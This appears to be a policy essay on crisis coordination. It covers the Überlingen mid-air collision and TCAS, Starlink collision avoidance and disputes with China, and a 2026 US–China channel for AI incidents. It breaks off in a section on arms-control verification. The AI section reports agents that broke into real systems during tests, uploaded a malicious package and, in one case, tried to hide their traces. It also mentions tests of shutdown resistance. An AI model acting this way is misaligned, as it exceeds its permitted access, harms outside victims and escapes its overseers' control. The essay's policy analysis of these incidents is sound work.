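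The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. A unit on each airliner sends radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The unit calculates each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and uses its antenna to find the direction. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), gives the thresholds at cruising height. With 48 seconds left, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". With 35 seconds left, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilot should respond within five seconds.

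The two units must send the aircraft in opposite directions. The first to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Every address is unique, so the units always reach a compatible answer without negotiating.

In most airliners a pilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre, so TCAS is not quite automated networked control. A rule requiring pilots to obey TCAS removes most of the difference, because the pilot then carries out the decision without first approving it.

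### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. A Russian Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Because of maintenance that night, his screen did not show the usual visual warning of a conflict, and the direct telephone lines to other control centres were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times. He was busy with a delayed Airbus and noticed the conflict about a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft.

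| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: descend. The pilot obeys | TCAS: climb. The crew has just begun to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: descend faster. The pilot obeys | |
| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear | |
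| 8 | | TCAS: climb faster. The crew keeps descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. He saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

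Either the controller or TCAS alone would have kept the aircraft apart. The Tupolev had descended by more than 1,000 feet when the paths crossed, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated at up to 3,000 feet a minute and could have opened a similar gap. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who could not see what TCAS was advising.

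The TCAS units could also have reversed their instructions, telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. But to prevent frequent reversals, the software allowed one only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed less than 100 feet apart, so the units never reversed their instructions. A later version, 7.1, improved the reversal logic for cases in which one aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

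### The rule to follow the machine

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, told pilots in one document to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but it dealt mainly with technical specifications. The Tupolev's own manual prohibited such manoeuvres but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator because the airline had none equipped with it.

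A similar collision nearly happened in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights, carrying 677 people in total, and told the wrong one to descend. That aircraft's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending. They missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and a violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators published their report less than two weeks after Überlingen, too late for any rule change to prevent that collision.

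In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against the advisory. Code7700, a website run by a pilot, says pilots who trained in the United States already worked this way.

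The BFU argued that pilots should obey TCAS because they have no better information in the seconds available. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height or path in the dark. Like the crew of the USS Vincennes, they overrode a machine that was right, though on a human controller's orders. The rule holds even though TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary alerts, according to slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and may disturb other traffic, while a pilot who ignores a genuine advisory also defeats the other pilot's manoeuvre.

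### Why rivals accepted the rule

A pilot who secretly ignores TCAS gains nothing and may die, unlike a state in the repeated game described earlier, which gains by cheating while the other keeps its promise. Game theorists call the pilots' situation a coordination problem, in which everybody wants to follow the same rule and the difficulty is agreeing on one. Pilots don't need the threat of punishment to follow such a rule, only confidence that the other crew knows it and has trained for it.

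States could also test the equipment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes how its engineers worked with the FAA to stress-test the decision software in simulations. American, European and international bodies published standards for it. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried the same American-made model, and Russia's training centres used instructors trained by the manufacturer. A Russian airline could therefore rely on an American machine without having to trust the American government.

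TCAS also avoids most of the transparency–security trade-off. It transmits little beyond what an airliner already gives air traffic controllers, and its software contains no military secrets. ICAO's rules cover only civil aircraft, so military aircraft can still fly with their transponders off.

Airlines adopted TCAS to keep access to European airspace as well as to guard against a shared danger. European states required it on large airliners entering their airspace, and the last exemptions ended in September 2001. Airlines from countries that did not require TCAS therefore had to install it or lose their European routes. In 2002 Russia did not require it for domestic flights, and the Tupolev's operator had fitted it only to aircraft that flew where it was compulsory.

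The equipment also helped investigators establish what had gone wrong. Fire and impact had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored data on both flight paths, and investigators read its memory at the manufacturer. Russia, Bahrain, Switzerland and the United States all had representatives in the German investigation. A record that every party can examine could also help establish the cause of an accident on a shared network.

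### How Starlink satellites decide to move

The American company SpaceX runs the satellite internet network Starlink. It sends the US military the predicted paths of its satellites, with estimates of how uncertain those paths are. The military compares the paths with its catalogue of satellites and debris and returns warnings of close approaches. According to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022), the satellites can then evaluate the risk and plan a manoeuvre without human input, while staff supervise.

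SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator, the FCC, that a Starlink satellite moves if the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. A large fleet needs a stricter threshold. An operator that ignored 200,000 encounters, each with a risk just below 1 in 10,000, could expect about 20 collisions, compared with 0.06 if each risk were just below SpaceX's threshold.

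From December 2025 to May 2026 Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or more than 1,100 a day. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* gives 144,404 for the six months to May 2025 and 50,666 for the six months before that. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* points out that SpaceX also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, so these figures do not show how much more crowded orbits have become.

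Five of the ten objects that caused the most Starlink manoeuvres in the latest period were Chinese. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their planned paths nor their contact details. SpaceX has an obvious interest in blaming other operators, but the Chinese company GalaxySpace has made a similar complaint about operators in general. At a conference in Sydney in 2025, its representative Peng Zhang said "we don't know who to talk to about satellite operations", according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*.

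SpaceX has agreed with some satellite operators on who should move to avoid a collision, so they do not have to contact each other each time. If another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, that operator is responsible while there is still plenty of time, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. SpaceX reports that, outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months.

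### China's complaint about its space station

*Note verbale dated 3 December 2021* (2021), a formal diplomatic message from the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, reported that China's space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. The station orbits at about 390 kilometres, and Starlink-1095 had descended from 555 to 382 kilometres before it came close on 1 July 2021. Starlink-2305 approached on 21 October while continuously manoeuvring, and China complained that the satellite's "manoeuvre strategy was unknown". China reminded other governments that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

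The United States replied in January 2022 that its military had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case, so it had not needed to send an emergency warning. It also said it was unaware of any Chinese attempt to make contact before the complaint, SpaceNews reported. China's foreign ministry said Chinese officials had emailed several times and received no answer. It also objected that the United States could not on its own set the threshold for an emergency, according to Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022).

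The astronomer Jonathan McDowell checked public orbital data and confirmed that both close passes had happened as China described. The Space Review quotes his estimate that the October pass would have been within one kilometre if the station had not moved. In July the Starlink satellite apparently made a small avoidance manoeuvre around the same time as the station, and the operators do not seem to have been in contact.

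### Why an unpredictable satellite is dangerous

Both governments could have been right about the October encounter, because the calculated chance of a collision depends on what an operator knows. A rough formula for two satellites passing at high speed is:

chance of collision ≈ (r² / 2s²) × e^(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the predicted distance at the closest point, r is the combined radius of the two craft, and s is the uncertainty in their relative position. The table uses illustrative values of 1 kilometre for d and 20 metres for r.

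| Uncertainty (s) | Calculated chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 200 metres | about 1 in 50 million |
| 1 kilometre | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 kilometres | about 1 in 500,000 |

An operator that knows its satellite's plans might be in the first row and see no reason to move, while another that has to guess them might be in the second row, where the risk exceeds the industry standard. The third row shows a weakness of the method, which is that the calculated risk falls when the data are very poor, because the other craft could be almost anywhere. NASA has therefore also used a simple warning box of 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres for the International Space Station. A predicted pass within one kilometre would be well inside it.

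Starlink satellites use electric thrusters, which can run for long periods while a satellite raises or lowers its orbit, so a path calculated from yesterday's observations may be wrong today. SpaceX has faced the same problem with other operators' satellites. In January 2026 it described a recent encounter with a satellite whose operator did not share its plans. The two satellites were predicted to pass about 9,000 metres apart until the other satellite manoeuvred five hours before the encounter, which cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite detected the change in time and moved away.

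When two craft are on course to collide, it can be worse for both to manoeuvre without coordinating than for only one to move. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide, and each can shift its path by 500 metres, up or down. If only one moves, they miss by 500 metres. If both move and choose independently, half the time they will pick the same direction and still collide. TCAS solves this problem in aircraft by sending each aircraft's choice to the other. Faster or more cautious software on one satellite does not solve it, because the other satellite's choice is still unknown.

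Satellite operators often have hours or days to decide how to avoid a collision, while pilots have seconds. Two officials could handle a few encounters by email, but at more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day, operators need either automatic messages or a standing rule about who moves.

### A message from Beijing and a near miss in December 2025

Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said contact with China's space agency had for years been "extremely crude" for political and legal reasons. NASA would email to ask the Chinese to keep their satellite on course while NASA moved its own, and often got no reply. In one case China moved its satellite anyway, without harm. The Space Review reported that on 2 October 2025 Drew announced that the Chinese agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA to propose that NASA keep its satellite on course while China moved its own. The contact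 had come the day before.

The proposal settled who would move, which is the main thing each side needs to know, and it revealed much less than a satellite's full schedule would. China may have become more concerned about safety in general, or it may have more to lose now that it is launching large satellite networks of its own.

One message between space agencies did not create a coordination system that covered companies. On 10 December 2025 a rocket from the Chinese company CAS Space released nine satellites. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, said that one of them passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres, and that as far as SpaceX knew nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators. CAS Space replied that it had checked its launch window against known satellites and debris, and that the encounter happened nearly 48 hours after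 the satellites separated from the rocket, when its part in the mission was over.

Both accounts can be true. According to SpaceX, the safety checks for a launch end between a day and several weeks before the US military has catalogued the new satellites and can screen them for collisions. In the meantime, other operators depend on the owner of a new satellite to publish its path. A launch company can therefore follow its own procedures and still leave nobody clearly responsible for preventing collisions during that period.

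### Proposals for common rules

In 2019 the UN committee on outer space adopted 21 voluntary guidelines, which encourage states to share contact details and orbital data and to check for possible collisions. The guidelines include no rule on which satellite should give way.

Operators disagree about how to improve coordination. In Sydney, Peng suggested a code of conduct, while Amazon and SpaceX mainly wanted reliable contact details, perhaps through the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. In July 2026 SpaceX proposed that the FCC require all operators, including foreign-licensed companies that want to offer services in the United States, to report on the health of their satellites. It also encouraged regulators to check the quality of the paths that operators publish. These measures would improve predictions but would not determine which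 satellite should move when two might collide.

Sharing planned paths is harder for satellites than for airliners because many satellites are military. One of the Chinese objects on SpaceX's list belongs to the Yaogan series, which Western analysts believe is used for reconnaissance. If China published the satellite's planned path, a rival would know when to hide equipment from it. The United States leaves the orbits of its secret satellites out of its public catalogue. Governments could reveal less by announcing only whether a satellite will hold its course or move during a particular encounter, although even this would confirm that they were tracking the other craft.

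The FCC could require satellite operators to provide better data before they can sell in the American market, much as Europe required aircraft entering its airspace to carry TCAS. Europe's rule worked on Russian airlines because they wanted to fly there. But a Chinese operator that sells nothing in the United States can ignore the FCC, even if its satellites cross Starlink's orbits.

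## The 2026 agreement on a US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI accidents. Each government gave the channel one sentence in its summit statement, and neither appears to have published rules for using it. By comparison, American and Chinese satellite operators often do not know whom to contact when two of their satellites may collide.

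### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement, a cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans still called the talks "candid and constructive". The two governments held no more formal talks on AI for over two years.

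After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American side at the talks in September, though officials had not settled the dates or the agenda.

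Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks as the first dialogue on the subject under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials therefore discussed AI in the same round as tariffs and the trade truce. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

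Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. China published a matching statement the next day. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

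### What prompted the talks

In May, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that the United States and China should try dialogue again after earlier failures, because AI models had become powerful tools for cyberattacks. Both governments worry that criminals could use such models and that the models could cause harm nobody ordered.

Several accidents during the summer showed that the second worry was realistic. Lim and Kok reported that in July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. Investigators found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

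Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

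A company that investigates its own accident has a reason to judge itself leniently, but it also has the best evidence, because its logs record the agent's instructions and much of what the agent did. A foreign victim sees only the intrusion. If the agent has hidden its traces, as the OpenAI agents reportedly tried to do, the victim has good reason to suspect an intelligence service. An accident can also reach a country that nobody targeted. Programmers all over the world download packages from public repositories, so a malicious package uploaded in an American test could end up on a Chinese company's computers.

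The disclosures came too late to have prompted the May agreement, but they made the incident channel easier to justify in September. They also gave the US government an unusual reason to want the channel, since all the known culprits were American.

### The missing November round

Both governments promised another exchange but gave slightly different dates. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House statement as saying "by November 2026" and the Chinese government's as saying "in November 2026".

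On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to "the competent department" but did not name it, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

The fullest description of the planned agenda is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss at November's AI dialogue"). Yuyuan Tantian, the publisher, is a social media account linked to Chinese state television. A Chinese participant in the negotiations told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would discuss the details in November. Yuyuan Tantian listed three subjects: which risks count as major, how to report incidents, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. On reporting, it said the governments should settle which events they must report,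 how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

Bessent described a similar but less binding agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither government appears to have announced that this round took place. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri discussed in the Chinese magazine Caixin what the dialogue should cover next, and the magazine's caption still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met privately around the Shenzhen summit or postponed the round, but they have published no results.

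### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was a formal agreement. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and no known official text contains the phrase. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails or a round of the dialogue. It reports only Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". BigGo Finance also reported an agreement to maintain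 the trade truce, whereas Reuters wrote that whether the truce continued would probably depend on another meeting in December. The report of guardrails may have been a loose summary of what Trump told reporters.

Bessent was more specific the next day on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, their agreement went well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

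But in the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement differently, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. His first description would cover an air-defence battery that picks its own targets, but this one might not, because a human could order the operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions to software. Xinhua's account includes neither description. A spoken summary by one government's finance minister is weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

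### An accident in a foreign network

The value of the incident channel depends on what happens after an accident. Suppose an American company is testing whether its AI agent can break into a simulated electricity company. A configuration error lets the agent reach the internet, and it enters the network of a real grid operator in China. It logs in with a stolen password, installs a program that lets it return, and begins to map the systems that control substations.

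The company may not notice at first. Its staff expect the agent to break into an electricity company, so the logs may look like a successful test. Chinese engineers may find the intruder first. They would see an intrusion from the United States that resembled what Volt Typhoon did to American utilities, and they might disconnect equipment to be safe.

If the company does notice, it has to decide whether to tell the government. Its engineers will want to stop the agent, but its lawyers may worry that reporting it means admitting a crime in another country. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. An agent can do a great deal of damage in that time, and the state's emergency office has no channel to the Chinese government.

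Then an official has to decide whether to call. The official may have only the company's word that the intrusion was an accident. A call would confirm to China that an American AI had entered its grid, and China could use the admission in public. The official may hope the Chinese engineers never notice, but if they discover the AI later and learn that Washington knew, the silence will look like proof of an attack.

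The transparency–security trade-off also applies to what the warning contains. To remove the intruder, the Chinese engineers need the addresses of the machines it entered, the passwords it used and the location of the program it left behind. To judge whether it was an accident, they would also want the agent's instructions and logs. These might reveal how capable an unreleased model was, or a software flaw that American intelligence wanted to keep for itself. For China, even a question about which machines were affected could draw attention to the important ones.

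### Telling an accident from an attack

A government that receives a warning has to judge how likely an attacker would be to send the same warning. Suppose the Chinese government initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. The table compares three situations, using illustrative figures.

| Warning | Sent after an accident | Sent after an attack | Chance of accident if a warning arrives | Chance of accident if none arrives |
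|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that it was an accident | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A list of every machine entered and how to remove the intruder | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| The same list, but the government hears of only half of all accidents in time | 45% | 10% | 82% | 38% |

An attacker loses almost nothing by making a bare statement, so the statement changes the receiver's mind only slightly. The detailed list is more convincing because an attacker who sent it would lose the access it had worked to gain. The Chinese engineers could also check the list against their own machines without inspecting anything in the United States. However, they could not be sure the list was complete, and an attacker might disclose ten machines to keep its access to an eleventh.

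In the last row, the companies often tell their government late or not at all, which makes silence much weaker evidence of intent. A receiver who did not know this would put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent when it was really 38 per cent, and might retaliate for something no government had ordered.

Suspicion also makes a good warning less convincing. In a crisis over Taiwan, China might initially see only a 10 per cent chance of an accident. The detailed list would raise that estimate to 50 per cent, but the bare statement would raise it only to 14 per cent.

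The United States and China have dealt with a disputed accident before. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington blamed on a targeting mistake. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. When the United States did explain, Beijing found the explanation unconvincing. A hotline that Chinese officials answered would have solved the problem of contact, but not Beijing's doubts about the explanation.

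### Which questions the public statements answer

The published statements leave most of this procedure open. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

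| Question in the example | Public answer by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does a break-in by a test agent count as an incident? | No definition. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and of threats to national security |
| Must the company tell its government? | None |
| Who sends the warning, and who receives it? | No office named |
| How quickly, and with what evidence? | Bessent wants "prompt" warnings. Nothing on evidence |
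| What must the receiver do? | None |

According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". This fits the example, in which one American company runs the agent and can stop it. It fits less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might learn of the attack from the news, and would have no logs and no way to switch the model off.

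The agreement also leaves unclear whether the Americans should use the AI channel or the line under the planned military memorandum if an agent enters a Chinese military network instead of a grid operator's. Using both would be sensible, provided the two messages were consistent.

Publishing less may have some advantages, because an attacker who knew the threshold could work out how much harm it could do without triggering a warning. The two governments may also have settled some details privately, but Yuyuan Tantian's account suggests they had not by the end of September, since it listed the same questions as work for November.

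### Two accounts of one agreement

The two September statements use different terms for AI. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for SI incidents. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government's English text uses "AI" throughout.

For now the term "superintelligence" is mostly a matter of style, because the White House uses it to mean AI in general. It could matter later, because many researchers use it only for systems far more capable than any human. An official who did not want to report an accident could argue that an ordinary agent was not an SI and that the channel did not apply. In 2015 the two governments avoided such arguments over trade secrets by publishing the same wording.

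The two countries differ more on rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted those talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The Trump administration has been especially hostile to global rules. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

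An incident channel suits this position because it does not restrict what either country's companies may build. China can accept it too, but wants it to be part of a wider arrangement. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

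Xi's calls for coordination do not show that China would accept strict limits. Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States. Like the nuclear statement, a general call for human control commits Beijing to little. It also appeals to governments that dislike American dominance in AI.

### China's world AI organisation and the UN dialogue

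In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The organization's stated aims include setting common standards and helping developing countries. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

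In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI. Together they could give governments a common assessment of the risks and a place to discuss them, but they were not designed for emergencies.

Neither body could easily replace a direct line, because a government that has just discovered an agent from one of its companies in a rival's grid will not want to tell a hundred other governments. But a wider body could do work that two rivals find difficult, such as defining severity grades for AI incidents. It could also include the countries where many victims would be, since a channel between Washington and Beijing does not warn, for example, a hospital in Brazil.

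Rivalry over who hosts the discussion may slow this down. The United States has little reason to join an organisation that China founded and hosts, and it also objects to global governance through the UN. American companies make many of the most powerful models, so an organisation without the United States would receive little information about accidents involving those models.

### A technical exchange or binding duties

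Those who favour a modest start want the two governments to exchange technical knowledge before they negotiate rules. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, experts looked for practical steps the dialogue could take, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Bessent's proposal to share testing methods would be an exchange of this kind. Each country could learn how the other checks whether a model will leave its test environment, without either side handing over the model or its results.

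The two countries can fairly safely share a test of whether a model resists shutdown. But a good test of hacking ability contains realistic targets and working solutions, so sharing it could also help the other side train a model that is better at hacking.

Former American officials defend the talks on less cooperative grounds. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read it, and they will share less if they expect the Americans to use the dialogue to look for weaknesses.

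Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees more value in a crisis procedure. He told Lim and Kok that the notification system requires the two countries only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He proposed named contacts, grades of incident and emergency procedures, which would fill most of the empty rows in the table above. Yuyuan Tantian goes further and asks for consequences when a government fails to report. It argues that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

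Abiri wants the dialogue to cover next what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would address the cause of accidents, whereas a warning comes only after something has gone wrong. They would also impose common rules on both countries' companies, the kind of restriction that Trump has resisted.

The modest approach is more likely to succeed in the short term, but exchanging testing methods would not have helped anyone in the example. The named contacts and the list of required information would have helped, and they need little more trust than the exchange does. California might act sooner than Washington. Jerry McNerney, a state senator there, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try out forms of cooperation and build trust while the federal government moved slowly. But a state cannot speak for the US armed forces or intelligence agencies, which China would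 suspect first after an incident.

### Chips, copied models and the lack of a lead agency

The dispute over chips gives China a reason to withhold honest warnings. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported that Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who reported that a Chinese model had escaped would supply evidence for that argument and for more restrictions.

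Accusations of copying have a similar effect. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China called the charge groundless. Details of how a Chinese model behaved in an accident might help American investigators show where it had learned that behaviour. If the National Security Agency also analysed incoming warnings, Chinese companies would have even more reason to keep them short.

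Companies on both sides will keep competing whatever the diplomats agree. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a key weakness. He thought the notification system was an easily achievable confidence-building measure but wondered whether the two governments would use it effectively.

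It is also unclear who is in charge. In Geneva in 2024, diplomats and White House security staff represented the United States, and the foreign ministry led China's delegation. In 2026 the US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy took over, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the first dialogue. China's foreign ministry has declined to answer questions about the next dialogue. None of these offices investigates computer intrusions.

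The link to trade helps because Trump and Xi both want the trade talks to continue, so officials who know each other meet often. But the link also means a trade dispute could close the channel, much as the invasion of Ukraine ended the US–Russian one in 2022.

The governments could test the arrangement before they settle all of this. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A joint exercise could go further than the UN's test messages. It could give each side a fictional break-in and measure how long the company's first report takes to reach an official in the other capital who has the authority to act on it.

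## Checking a rival's AI data centres without trusting its equipment

A warning channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. An agreement limiting what AI developers may build would need earlier checks, on computers that the rival owns, guards and repairs. An inspector would need to know where those computers are, what they have run, and whether the agreement allowed it.

Suppose two countries agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. Training is the long computation that creates a model, and the same chips can also run finished models for customers. An inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre which of these its chips are doing. Even with a complete record of the chips' work, the inspector would still have to judge whether a particular job was banned, and the record would not reveal a second data centre that nobody had declared.

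### Telling two missiles apart through a sealed canister

American and Soviet inspectors solved a simpler version of this problem under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that some might contain SS-20s. Opening every canister would have exposed a missile the treaty did not cover.

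According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the negotiators relied on the different patterns of neutrons emitted by the SS-25, which carried one nuclear warhead, and the SS-20, which carried three. A detector could measure these patterns from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured both types at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. If a later reading differed from this benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings were.

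Soviet officials could watch every measurement, and both sides recorded and processed the data. The detector mainly confirmed the number of warheads, which the Americans already believed they knew, and revealed little else about the missile. It was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the first detectors and that inspectors later used them under the START and New START treaties.

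Equipment that both sides have agreed to can still cause disputes. A separate scanner at the Votkinsk missile factory came into use late, and in March 1990 a missile left the factory during a dispute over the scanner. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

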